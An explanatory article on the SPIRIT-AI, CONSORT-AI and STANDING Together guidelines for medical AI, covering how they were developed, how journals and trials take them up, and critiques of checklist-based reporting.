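# Influence and criticism of Xiaoxuan Liu's reporting and dataset guidelines for medical AI

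## What the three guidelines ask for

SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI and STANDING Together are guidelines for people who test medical artificial intelligence or assemble datasets for it. The first two date from 2020 and concern randomised trials, which assign participants by chance to an intervention or a comparison. SPIRIT-AI covers the trial protocol, the plan investigators write in advance, and CONSORT-AI covers the report they publish afterwards. STANDING Together, published in medical journals in December 2024, makes 29 recommendations on documenting health datasets and using them to build and test medical AI.

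Xiaoxuan Liu co-led SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI and was Chief Investigator of STANDING Together. She is a former NHS eye doctor, and the University of Birmingham's profile page, *Dr Xiaoxuan Liu MBChB, PhD*, lists her as an honorary associate professor there, Principal Scientist and Health Research Lead at Microsoft AI, and a deputy editor of the journal NEJM AI. She worked on all three guidelines with her Birmingham colleagues Alastair Denniston, a consultant ophthalmologist, and Melanie Calvert, who directs the Centre for Patient Reported Outcomes Research.

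### The 2019 review

By 2019 researchers had published many studies applying deep learning (software that learns patterns from large numbers of examples) to medical images, and some reported that it beat doctors. Before the guidelines were written, Liu, Denniston and others reviewed the studies that compared such models with health professionals. The most widely repeated figure comes from Denniston, who said in the University of Birmingham's press release *Artificial intelligence may be as effective as health professionals at diagnosing disease* (2019) that of more than 20,500 articles, less than 1% were designed and reported robustly enough for independent reviewers to have high confidence in their claims.

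The 99% is the share of literature search results that were excluded, so it doesn't mean that 99% of medical AI studies are bad. AuntMinnieEurope's report *Lancet* (2019) gives the total as more than 20,000 unique abstracts, of which 82 studies (about 0.4%) met the eligibility criteria. Those criteria were largely about subject matter. According to *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019), a study had to compare deep learning with health professionals in classifying disease from images. Studies of waveforms, or of tracing the outline of a structure within an image, were excluded however good they were.

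The 82 studies themselves are better evidence of a problem. Only 25 tested the model on images from outside the sample used to produce it, so roughly 70% did not show how the model would perform elsewhere. Of those 25, only 14 compared the AI and the professionals on the same images. Only four studies gave the professionals the extra clinical information they would normally have, and most did not report missing data. In the 14 studies that used the same images, taking each study's most accurate result, the models detected 87.0% of disease and the professionals 86.4%. The models correctly cleared 92.5% of healthy cases and the professionals 90.5%, and the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures. The studies were published between January 2012 and June 2019, so they do not show what current systems can do. But their weaknesses explain why Liu and colleagues finished by calling for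 reporting standards written for deep learning.

### How a panel produces a reporting guideline

A reporting guideline is a numbered list of the minimum information, or items, that a research paper or protocol should contain. CONSORT-AI extends CONSORT, which dates from 1996 and whose 2010 version has 25 items for reports of randomised trials, such as how the investigators generated the random sequence and how many participants dropped out. SPIRIT, from 2013, is the equivalent for trial protocols. Neither was written with AI in mind, so neither has an item on which version of the software was used or what happened when a scan was too blurred to read. The AI extensions add such items, and researchers running an AI trial are supposed to follow both the original guideline and its extension.

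A guideline of this kind covers how a trial is written up. In *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020) state that they do not aim to prescribe how to run an AI trial. Liu repeats the point in *Beyond the Hype* (2026), an episode of NEJM AI Grand Rounds, where she describes reporting guidelines as tools for transparency rather than prescriptions. A trial with a poor comparison group can therefore satisfy every item, as long as its authors describe that group in full. The hope is that editors and readers will then notice the weakness.

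The team chose the items through a Delphi process, in which experts vote and comment over repeated rounds to work towards consensus (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). They first searched the US trial registry in May 2019 and found 316 registered AI trials, only seven of which had published results. They drew up 29 candidate items from these trials, the 2019 review and consultation with experts. They then invited 169 people to vote online, including clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, company representatives, journal editors, regulators and patients. In the first round, 103 people responded, scoring each item from 1 (not important) to 9 (critical), and 91 of them returned for the second. Participants also proposed 12 more items.

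In January 2020, 31 of the participants met in Birmingham for two days, discussed all 41 items and voted anonymously on each. An item needed 80% of the votes to be included. After merging and splitting some items, they included 14 in CONSORT-AI, and another 34 people then checked the wording. Nature Medicine, the BMJ and The Lancet Digital Health all published the two guidelines in September 2020.

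This is a respectable way to pool judgement, but the panel had little evidence to judge from. There were seven published trials and no published protocols, so the experts were mostly predicting what future reports would leave out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that completed trials did not always support their decisions. They chose to issue the guidelines early, before poor reporting became a habit. They also had some support from journal editors on the panel, who reported that the manuscripts they received often lacked details of the AI itself.

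### The items, applied to an invented trial

Suppose twelve high-street opticians test an AI that reads retinal scans for diabetic eye disease. Every patient's scan is randomly assigned to be read by either the AI or a hospital grader. The investigators count how many patients with sight-threatening disease see a specialist within four weeks. CONSORT-AI lists what they should report when they publish the trial.

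Three items concern intended use. The title or abstract should make clear that the intervention involves AI, name the type of model and state its purpose. The introduction should explain where the AI fits in the clinical pathway and who its users are. The same software could replace the hospital grader or give the optician a second opinion, and a good result in one role is weak evidence for the other.

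Input data takes up four items, more than any other subject. The investigators give separate entry criteria for patients and scans, because someone with diabetes who meets every condition may still have a scan too dark for the AI to read. The paper should report that as an exclusion at the level of the data. (If the scan had come after randomisation, dropping it would count as an exclusion from the analysis, and the patient-flow diagram should show it.) The investigators also describe how the opticians acquired and selected the scans, and how they handled poor or missing ones. If one scan in ten is unreadable and the investigators discard it without saying so, the AI looks better than it would in an optician's shop, and readers can't tell whether those patients got a repeat scan, a hospital appointment or nothing. The item on poor-quality data nearly failed. It got 77% at the Birmingham meeting,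 and passed with 97% only after the group had rewritten it.

Two more items cover the algorithm's version and its setup at each site. Trial authors should state which version they used. According to the accompanying explanation, they should also say whether it matches the version in earlier studies and whether it changed during the trial. They should describe how they fitted the AI into each site, including the make of camera, the connection to a remote server, and any retuning on local patients. The panel discussed AI that keeps learning from new data while in use, but left it out for lack of real examples in health care.

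Three items cover how people use the AI. Researchers should report who handled the input and with what expertise, for instance whether the optician picked the best of several images and had any training in doing so. They should also report what the AI produced, which might be a yes or no, a probability or an instruction to refer, and how that output fed into decisions. If the plan was to refer everyone above a 60% probability of disease, they should report that threshold and whether the opticians stuck to it. Without this information, a disappointing trial is hard to interpret, because the AI may have been right and the opticians may have ignored it.

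The item on errors requires authors to describe the results of any analysis of the AI's mistakes and how they identified them, or to explain why they did no such analysis. Authors can therefore meet it without analyzing mistakes at all, even though the panel worried a good deal about safety here, because a change to an image that a person can't see can still change the AI's answer. Liu and colleagues also encourage investigators to compare error rates across groups of patients, but none of the 14 items requires it, so the invented trial's authors could report nine missed cases without stating whether all nine were in patients over 80.

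Under the final item, authors report whether and how others can obtain the AI or its code, and on what terms. They can meet this requirement by stating that the software is proprietary and unavailable.

SPIRIT-AI has 15 items, and 14 of them are the same requirements in the future tense, such as which version the investigators will use, how they will handle poor scans and how they plan to analyse errors. The other item requires investigators to describe existing evidence on the AI, or say that there is none, and to consider whether that evidence came from a similar use, setting and population. A reader who has both the protocol and the trial report can check one against the other. If the protocol gave a referral threshold of 60% and the report gives 75%, the investigators should explain the change.

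### STANDING Together

The third guideline addresses algorithmic bias by focusing on the data. Algorithmic bias means that an AI system systematically performs worse for some groups of people or treats them worse, which can happen even when it does well on average. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm for allocating health-care resources whose training data used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had historically received too little care for their needs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Finding the problem required checking what the spending data measured, since a larger dataset of the same kind would have had the same flaw.

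The recommendations fall into two parts because they address two groups of people who often never meet. Eighteen are for dataset curators, who create datasets and make them available. If a hospital releases a large collection of retinal scans, for example, its documentation should say in plain language what the collection contains, where the scans came from, why the hospital assembled them, how it sampled them, and what changed over the years, such as a new camera. It should also say which groups of patients are present, which are known to be missing, and how attributes like ethnicity were recorded. Six of the 18 deal directly with sources of bias: general limitations, alterations to the data, missing values, measurement that works differently across groups, people excluded by the collection process, and labels. A label for a scan would be a grader's verdict of "disease" or "no disease",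 and the documentation should say who decided and how. The remaining three cover ethics and governance, public involvement, and any earlier assessment of bias.

The other 11 are for people who use datasets to develop or evaluate an AI. Most of them depend on a term the project coined, "contextualised groups of interest". These are groups of people who share attributes with a known or suspected link to unequal health outcomes, where that link is relevant to the AI's intended use. No fixed list would work, because an attribute such as caste may be relevant in one country and meaningless in another. For the retinal AI, developers might name older patients, whose cataracts can blur a scan, or people in poor districts who tend to miss screening. Groups can also combine attributes, such as age and gender.

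Developers should name these groups in advance, check whether the data represent them, and report the AI's performance for each group with a measure of uncertainty. They should then look for performance gaps in groups they had not thought of, say what any gap could mean for patients, and write down how they will monitor and reduce the risk. These recommendations go further than CONSORT-AI, which a trial report can satisfy without any subgroup results. Alderman and colleagues also ask developers to report any statistical techniques they use to even out performance across groups, but take no position on whether to use them.

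The project ran another modified Delphi process from 2022 to 2023. The University of Birmingham's announcement, *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias in Medical AI* (2024), cites more than 350 experts from 58 countries, but that count includes countries whose only link to the project was someone who opened the draft on its website. In the first Delphi round, 194 people from 25 countries voted. The second round had 106 voters, and the third, which dealt with a single late item, had 71.

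The online votes didn't remove any items either, because removal needed the support of 75% of voters and no item reached that threshold. Items were cut at a two-day meeting of 26 people in Birmingham in June 2023, where an item needed 70% of the vote to stay. Participants removed three items and added one. Alderman and colleagues raise the possibility that tired survey respondents simply accept most items, and they note that working online and in English will have excluded some people. The recommendations may still be right, but the figure of "58 countries" better describes how widely the drafts circulated than who decided on the final items.

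CONSORT-AI is a checklist with a column for the page number where each item appears. Alderman and colleagues hope their recommendations will be about "culture change rather than checklists". They want curators and developers to answer each recommendation with a reflective statement instead of a yes or no. A team that cannot meet a recommendation should say so, explain why, and flag the gap as a source of uncertainty that could contribute to harm. This implies that a dataset with openly documented gaps is better than one with no documentation, which is hard to dispute. The drawback is that two honest assessors could disagree about whether a reflective statement is good enough, which seldom happens with an item like a software version number.

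## How far journals and trials follow CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI

"Uptake" of a reporting guideline can mean that people cite it, that a journal or public body endorses (recommends) or mandates (requires) it, or that trial authors follow it by reporting the information it lists. One doesn't guarantee another. For example, a regulator can name CONSORT-AI without asking anyone to use it, and a trial report can cover nearly every item without mentioning the guideline.

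### Citations by official bodies

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) write in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* that CONSORT-AI had more than 400 citations, and that the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had all referred to it. The documents containing these references commit the three bodies to very little.

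The US FDA names CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI in its discussion paper on AI in drug development, issued in May 2023 and revised in February 2025. They appear in brackets, as examples in a question to companies and researchers about how they document the development and performance of AI models. The FDA states that the paper is not guidance or policy and does not endorse any specific approach. The paper is also mostly about AI as a tool for developing drugs, for instance to choose trial sites or predict doses, whereas CONSORT-AI is for trials that test the AI itself.

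For the MHRA, Martindale and colleagues cite a G7 paper that the regulator did not issue, the UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Principles for the Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence or Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2021). The paper says manufacturers "should transparently report studies" using the most appropriate international standard, and gives CONSORT-AI as the example for randomised trials. This endorses CONSORT-AI but does not bind manufacturers, because the paper proposes principles for countries to build into their own systems. The passage does not mention SPIRIT-AI.

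The WHO reference is to a 2021 framework on generating evidence for AI medical devices, which Harvard Medical School developed with the WHO. The school's *Global application of AI-based Medical Devices* describes the framework as targeted at developers and researchers, so it is advice to the people who run studies. The Pan American Health Organization has also published Liu and colleagues' CONSORT-AI paper in its own journal, which helps to spread the text but doesn't commit the organisation to it.

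### Journal policies

Journals have more leverage, because an editor can hold a paper back until its authors attach the checklist. But when Martindale and colleagues read the online instructions of the 52 journals in their review, only three named CONSORT-AI. The Lancet Digital Health and The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology mandated it, and Ophthalmology Science recommended it. Nature Medicine, also one of the 52, did not name it, although it had published CONSORT-AI in 2020. By comparison, 28 of the journals mandated the parent guideline, CONSORT 2010, and another seven recommended it.

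This was the case even though the guideline's working group had contacted editors at more than 110 journals. Many journals seem to assume that a general pointer is enough. Twenty-three of the 52 referred authors to the EQUATOR Network, an online catalogue of reporting guidelines, where they would have to find CONSORT-AI themselves. Martindale and colleagues suggest that submission systems could instead have authors enter their study type and automatically provide the right checklist.

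The count dates from May 2023 and may have risen since. It also covers only what journals ask for, and a journal can require a checklist without its staff reading the completed form.

### The 65 trials

In September 2022, Martindale and colleagues searched for randomised trials of AI submitted to journals after CONSORT-AI came out. They found 65, including 24 from China and 12 from the US. The most common systems flagged suspicious growths during endoscopy (13 trials), enhanced medical images (11) or classified them (9). Seven trials tested chatbots, all older than ChatGPT.

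The median trial met 90% of the 51 CONSORT-AI items, but 37 of those come from the original CONSORT and are not about AI. On the 14 AI items alone, the median was 86%, so a typical trial missed two of them.

Reporting varied by item. All the trial reports included the AI's intended use, its output and how that output fed into decisions, but these are hard to leave out of a paper about a medical AI. Only 20% included the algorithm's version, and only 42% included whether and how others could access the AI or its code. The version matters because companies sell AI devices using evidence from trials that are several years old. Without it, a hospital can't tell whether the software on offer is the software the investigators tested.

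Only ten of the 65 reports cited CONSORT-AI. Their median adherence to it was 96%, compared with 84% for the 41 reports that cited no reporting guideline. The 84% is more surprising, because it means a typical report in that group included most of the items CONSORT-AI recommends without citing it.

The 90% figure may be too high. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if they judged that it didn't apply to the trial. They also relaxed the item requiring the type of model in the title or abstract, after noticing how often abstracts left it out. People with a stake in the guideline also made the close calls. Liu, who helped write CONSORT-AI, was one of the two people who scored the AI items, and Denniston, Calvert and Cruz Rivera, who also helped write it, were co-authors of the review. The stated reason for involving them was to make sure that the team interpreted each item correctly,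 which is sensible, and the team did publish some unflattering results.

A fair number of the judgments were close. The reviewers struggled to separate the entry criteria for input data from the handling of poor-quality data, and they weren't sure what would count as a "performance error" for an AI that delivers talking therapy. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, which tested six language models as adherence checkers on 41 trials. The best model agreed with published human ratings 86.5% of the time and the worst 61.9%, but these were early-2024 models, so their scores are little guide to how current ones would perform. The more lasting result is that Luo and colleagues' own ratings of the trials fell well short of perfect agreement with the earlier human ratings (a kappa of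 0.65, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The only trials in the review that met every CONSORT-AI item were the two published in journals that required it. That is encouraging, but two trials is a small sample, and both appeared in selective Lancet-family journals, where editing is likely to be strict anyway.

An earlier review, Shahzad, Ayub and Siddiqui's *Quality of reporting of randomised controlled trials of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), found that eight of 42 trials from 2015 to 2021 left out more than half of the checklist.

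### Protocols and SPIRIT-AI

Much less is known about SPIRIT-AI. The main evidence comes from Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, who looked for trials in general practice and similar settings up to November 2024. They found 19 trial reports and 21 protocols, and scored them on the AI items only. The reports met 65% of the CONSORT-AI items and the protocols met 68% of the SPIRIT-AI items. The fair comparison for the 65% is therefore Martindale and colleagues' 86% rather than their 90%, and it is still a good deal lower. (Zhong and colleagues gave each item a plain yes or no, with no "not applicable" to lift the score.)

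The protocols covered the AI's purpose well, but few covered its errors or poor-quality input data. All 21 explained the AI's intended use and how its output would contribute to decisions, and 18 described the existing evidence for the AI. Eleven gave the version of the algorithm. Only five described how the investigators would look for the AI's errors or explained why they wouldn't, and only two described how they would handle poor-quality input data.

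These omissions are more serious in a protocol than the percentages suggest. If investigators don't specify in advance how they will handle unreadable scans, they can decide after seeing the results without anyone being able to tell. Checking a trial against its plan also requires both the protocol and the report, which are often hard to obtain together. Only five of the 35 trials in the primary care review had published both, and only 31% of the trials in Martindale and colleagues' review reported where to find the full protocol.

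The sample is small, and some of the protocols date from 2018 and 2019, before SPIRIT-AI existed. The 68% figure therefore describes how closely primary care protocols match the guideline, but it can't measure how well investigators follow it.

### Generative AI

Both guidelines predate the spread of generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports, published from 2022 to April 2026, of 73 such trials with 24,150 participants in total. All but one of the reports concerned large language models, and 45 involved OpenAI's GPT models. The AI's most common purpose was to give medical information to patients and the public, followed by mental health support and help with clinical decisions.

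Nine of the 74 reports (12%) cited CONSORT-AI, compared with 15% of the trials in Martindale and colleagues' review. The share would probably have risen if many journals had started requiring the checklist since May 2023. The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI met only 64.0% of the items that applied to them, and the other 65 met 46.6%.

Ko and colleagues attribute the missing information to three causes, which have different remedies. One is that authors ignore items that apply to their trial, such as whether others can access the AI and what expertise users needed to handle the input. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI reported both of these items more often, which Ko and colleagues take as a sign that enforcing the existing guideline would help.

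In other cases the item doesn't fit the technology. Investigators who test an AI on retinal scans can set a minimum image quality and count the scans that fall below it. A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain may be vague, leave out their age or contradict an earlier message, and each new message is another unscreened input. Ko and colleagues would keep the input items but rewrite them so that authors report whether users typed freely or filled in a template, and describe any filtering before the text reached the model.

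The version item has a similar problem. OpenAI has released several models under the name GPT-4, and companies often update their products without announcing what changed. Many of the tools in these trials also combine a language model with a search system and a set of documents, so no single version number identifies them.

The third cause is that no item covers the information. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that shapes every answer a model gives, and only 20 of the 74 reports disclosed one. Inference settings control how the model generates text. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency cases. When they raised the temperature, a setting for randomness, from 0 to 1, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell from 100% to 89.4%, and the average number of different diagnoses rose from 4.5 to about 26. Two trials of the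 same model could therefore test what are in effect different interventions and both fully comply with CONSORT-AI.

This third cause is the best supported of the three, because anyone can confirm it by reading the checklist. The distinction between the other two is less certain. It rests partly on which items the nine citing reports did better on, and a real difference could easily go unnoticed in so few reports.

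All 23 reports of tools for clinicians explained how the AI's output contributed to decisions, but only six of the 38 reports of tools for patients and the public did so. Patients are less likely than doctors to spot a wrong answer, so readers most need to know what instructions users had when the tool is for patients.

### Comparing the reviews

Set side by side, the reviews agree on some items and are wildly apart on others.

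| What authors should report | 65 AI trials, 2020–2022 | 19 primary care trial reports | 21 primary care protocols | 74 generative AI trial reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 63% | 52% | 23% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 16% | 14% | 42% |
| Handling of poor-quality input data | 63% | 11% | 10% | 0% |

The first and last columns differ in scoring method as well as technology, so the comparison can't establish that generative AI made reporting of one item fall sharply and left the other two unchanged. Ko and colleagues split most items into sub-questions and counted an item as reported only if the paper covered every sub-question that applied. They also left "not applicable" items out of the calculation, whereas Martindale and colleagues had counted them as met.

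The item on access to the AI has only one sub-question, so the two reviews assessed it in nearly the same way, and both found 42%. The item on the AI's version has several, including whether the version changed during the trial. A report that just says "GPT-4" gets partial credit, and the 23% excludes partial credit. Because the 23% comes from a stricter test than the earlier 20%, reports of generative AI trials may well state versions somewhat better than the table suggests.

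The item on poor-quality data has eight sub-questions, some of which apply only in certain trials. Most papers would fail a rule that required them to answer every sub-question, whatever kind of AI they tested. To check for this, Ko and colleagues calculated the average share of sub-questions that each report answered. The score for how investigators acquired and selected the input data rose from 12% to 46%, so the strict rule had missed a lot of partial reporting. The score for poor-quality data rose from 0% to only 5%. Strict scoring therefore explains little of the 0%, and the item's poor fit with typed conversations probably explains more.

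The technology may not account for the whole drop from 63%. Zhong and colleagues scored the item yes or no and found 11%, even though more than half of their trials tested something other than a language model. The 63% therefore looks like the outlier, and a likely reason is the "not applicable" rule. Martindale and colleagues point out that some AI systems, especially in endoscopy, automatically discard images they can't process, so the item may not apply to them. Endoscopy trials made up a fifth of Martindale's sample.

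### Whether the guideline caused any of this

None of these studies shows that CONSORT-AI improved reporting, although it would be odd if filling in a checklist had no effect at all. In both large reviews, trials that cited the guideline were reported more fully than trials that didn't, and five of the six trials that met all 14 AI items in Martindale and colleagues' review said they had used it. But authors choose whether to cite a guideline. A careful team with a good statistician is more likely to look up the right checklist, and would probably have written a fuller report without it.

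Martindale and colleagues' own data give some support to this worry. In journals that mandated only CONSORT 2010, the median trial met 86% of the AI items, against 79% in journals that mandated no guideline. CONSORT 2010 has no AI items, so the mandate didn't require authors to report them. The natural explanation is stricter editors or more careful authors, which could equally explain the higher scores of the trials that cited CONSORT-AI.

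Neither review found an improvement over time, which would have been some evidence that the guideline works. Among the 65 trials, adherence had a slightly negative correlation with publication date that was not statistically significant, and Ko and colleagues found no item that differed by year of publication. Neither review scored a matching set of trials from before September 2020, so there is no baseline. A journal could test the guideline's effect much better by sending the checklist to a random half of the authors who submit AI trials and comparing the two groups' papers.

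## Complete reporting, trial quality and the other medical AI guidelines

Supporters of reporting guidelines argue that they lead to better trials, because a full report exposes a trial's flaws, editors and regulators hold those flaws against it, and researchers respond by designing better trials. Liu and colleagues rely on the first step of this argument when they write that complete reports let readers "assess the presence of bias in the results". The conclusion appears in CHART, a guideline Liu co-authored for studies of health chatbots. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe CHART as a reporting guideline rather than a tool for judging studies, but they hope that attention to its items will indirectly make the research more rigorous.

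I think the first step mostly holds. The other two have much less evidence behind them.

### A weak trial with a perfect report

Suppose a hospital tests an AI that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It randomises 60 emergency patients, half to doctors who see the AI's output and half to doctors who don't. The outcome is whether the doctor makes the correct diagnosis. The two investigators who installed the software decide which diagnoses are correct, and they know which patients were in the AI group. Nobody records whether patients were treated sooner or recovered. Doctors correctly diagnose 24 of 30 patients with the AI and 18 of 30 without it.

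The paper can meet every CONSORT-AI item, for 100% adherence. It gives the software version, the rule for rejecting blurred images and the way the output reached the doctor. It also states that everyone knew who had the AI, and that the investigators chose 60 patients because that was how many they could recruit in a month.

A risk-of-bias assessment would reveal a flaw in the invented trial that this score misses. The standard tool for randomised trials is RoB 2, from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and whether the investigators picked which result to report. The trial would be rated poorly on measurement because the people marking the diagnoses had a stake in the software and knew when the doctor had used it.

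RoB 2 assesses only bias, though, so it would not catch the trial's other weaknesses. The trial is small, which makes its result imprecise. The 20-point gap is compatible with the AI making doctors anywhere from 3 points worse to 43 points better. The trial also used one hospital and measured no patient outcome, which would limit conclusions about other hospitals or patients' health even if the marking were perfectly blind. Reviewers account for these problems with GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a whole body of evidence, which lowers the rating for imprecision and indirectness as well as for bias.

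Real trials can be just as narrow. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 heart trials. One of them involved 37 health professionals at a single US centre and measured how fast they could get one standard ultrasound view of the heart. The AI saved 28 seconds. Speed is a reasonable thing to measure, but this result shouldn't be cited as evidence that patients do better.

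### Whether well-reported trials are better trials

In *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022) assessed reporting and bias in 41 trials published up to October 2021. No trial met all 11 CONSORT-AI criteria they used, and 38 did not analyse the AI's errors. Seven trials (17%) were at high risk of bias, and 21 were single-site trials. Most of the trials came out before the guideline or within months of it, so they provide little evidence of whether CONSORT-AI works.

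Plana and colleagues list the trials behind each figure, which allows a rough check on whether good reporting and low bias go together. Thirteen trials met at least eight of the 11 criteria, and none of the seven trials at high risk of bias is among them. If reporting and bias were unrelated, that would happen about one time in 20. But the most common type of bias shows the reverse pattern. Eight of the 13 best-reported trials raised at least some concern about how the investigators measured the outcome, compared with 11 of the other 28. The numbers are small, so I wouldn't put much weight on either comparison.

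*Concordance with CONSORT-AI guidelines in reporting of randomised controlled trials*, a review of cancer trials, found a clearer gradient, with adherence to CONSORT at 57% in trials at serious risk of bias, 71% at moderate risk and 84% at low risk.

One explanation is that careful, well-funded teams do both things well. All eight heart trials that cited CONSORT-AI enrolled more than 500 patients, while the median across Ong and colleagues' review was 455. Another is that the two measures aren't independent, because an assessor can't give a good rating to something the paper doesn't describe. Poor reporting therefore makes a trial look biased whether or not it is. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) found that none of 101 studies was at low risk of bias, and the recurring weaknesses included a reporting failure, "limited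 transparency in prompting or model handling".

One trial shows how far the two can come apart. In 2021 Yao and colleagues published a US primary care trial, with 22,641 patients, of an AI that reads electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart. The paper cited CONSORT-AI, and it is one of the 13 best-reported trials in Plana's review. Ong and colleagues nevertheless rated it at high risk of bias. (Plana and colleagues had raised a concern about its outcome measurement but did not rate it high-risk overall, so judgements of bias vary between assessors too.)

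Nine of the 31 heart trials were at high risk of bias, and journals still published them. Twenty-two of the 31 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, but most of those outcomes were steps in care, such as the time a procedure took. Only three trials had a hard clinical endpoint (death, a new vascular event or the return of the disease) as their main outcome. Ong and colleagues rated the certainty of every pooled result as low or very low. Their most striking result was a 26% reduction in major cardiovascular events from AI that helps doctors act on images, but it lost statistical significance when they removed any one of its three trials. Their ratings did penalise the trials' weaknesses, but only after publication, and the reviewers had no power over the researchers who ran the trials. Journals may be rejecting worse trials than these, but a review of published work can't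 show whether they are.

If researchers were responding with better designs, the share of trials at low risk of bias should be rising. Three reviews give a rough idea of whether it is.

| Review | Trials | Low risk | Some concerns | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* (2021) | 65 | 26% | 39% | 35% |
| Ong and colleagues (2026) | 31 | 23% | 48% | 29% |
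| *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) | 54 | 30% | 48% | 22% |

The share of trials at low risk of bias has barely changed. The share at high risk is lower in the newer reviews, but the 2021 review included trials of traditional statistical tools, which did worst. Among its deep learning trials, 46% were at low risk and 18% at high risk. The reviews cover different fields, so they don't prove that nothing has improved. Still, 28 of Ong's 31 trials were published after CONSORT-AI, and fewer than a quarter of the 31 were at low risk.

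Part of the difficulty is that a doctor can hardly use an AI without knowing it. Investigators can still blind the people who assess the outcome, or choose an outcome that needs no judgement, such as death. A reporting item on blinding gives them no reason to do either, because they can satisfy it by reporting that nobody was blinded.

### Checklists as quality scores

Reviewers often treat adherence to reporting guidelines as if it measured the quality of a study. For example, *Screen Time, Child Depression, and Anxiety During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026), which is not about AI, assessed bias with STROBE, a reporting checklist for observational studies, on a scale from 0 to 21. All 23 studies in its table scored between 18 and 20, so the scores hardly distinguish the studies.

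Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, object to this practice partly because of how adherence is measured. Teams set different thresholds for a well-reported paper, such as 70% or 80% adherence, and some score items yes or no while others use a five-point scale. Two papers with the same total may also have left out quite different things. Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, concedes that her own work had this problem, since she gave trial abstracts a total score that weighted every item equally, using a checklist that nobody had validated as a measuring instrument. If CONSORT-AI items were weighted equally, a sentence saying the software is unavailable would score as much as an account of how its output changed doctors' decisions.

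The guideline authors reply that they never offered a quality score. Liu and colleagues describe the parent CONSORT checklist as "minimum reporting content", so a paper that scores 100% has met the minimum for reporting but has not shown that its trial was sound. Logullo and colleagues agree, so the dispute is with people who use the checklists to score quality. Logullo and colleagues would also like guideline developers to publish a scoring form, as the team behind TRIPOD, a guideline for prediction models, has done. With a standard form, Ko and colleagues would not have had to devise their own sub-questions.

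I find the reply convincing within its scope, but it drops the stronger claim that adherence makes trials better, which still needs its own evidence.

### Guidelines for other stages of research

CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI apply late in the development of a medical AI, at the stage that *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines' Adherence in Nephrology* (2024) equates with phase 3 trials. Other guidelines cover earlier work. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for studies that develop or test a prediction model, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of stroke. STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare the AI's answers with a trusted reference test. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early clinical use, when a team first tries the system with real clinicians and patients. Problems found at this stage are easier to fix. For example, a team that finds that one scan in ten is unreadable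 can replace the camera before starting a randomised trial.

Unlike the reporting guidelines, FUTURE-AI (2025) makes recommendations for building trustworthy medical AI, under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. A developer who follows them closely could still write a poor trial report, and a perfect CONSORT-AI report could describe a system that fails to meet most of them.

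### Reviews of the guidelines themselves

Shiferaw, Roloff and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines and Standard Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, had four appraisers score nine guidelines with AGREE II, a 23-item tool. DECIDE-AI scored highest for rigour of development, followed by SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI. The guidelines were weakest on applicability, which is how well a document helps people put it into practice, for instance by discussing likely obstacles. The lowest applicability score was 26%. The low scores fit the poor uptake by journals that Martindale and colleagues found. The high scores for rigour reflect how well a panel worked and can't show that its guideline improves research. AGREE II was built for guidelines on treating patients, and the appraisers had to neutralise two items that didn't fit.

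Most other medical AI reporting guidelines were developed less rigorously. *Lack of methodological rigor and limited coverage of generative artificial intelligence* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 AI reporting guidelines. About a third followed the EQUATOR Network's recommendations for developing a guideline, and 40% described how they were developed. A fifth covered medical imaging and overlapped heavily with one another. Only 7.4% addressed generative AI.

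The number of guidelines is a common complaint. López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026), call the field "rapidly expanding but fragmented". They counted 46 frameworks up to February 2026, fewer than the 68 that Luo, Wang and colleagues had found up to the end of 2024, so reviewers don't agree on which frameworks to count. Reviews can also add to the number. *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies* (2023) assessed 27 existing guidelines and checklists, found that few had used a Delphi process, and issued a new one.

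The large number of guidelines matters little for an ordinary trial of an image-reading AI, since CONSORT-AI is the obvious choice. Choosing a guideline for a language model trial is harder because CONSORT-AI lacks items on prompts and model settings.

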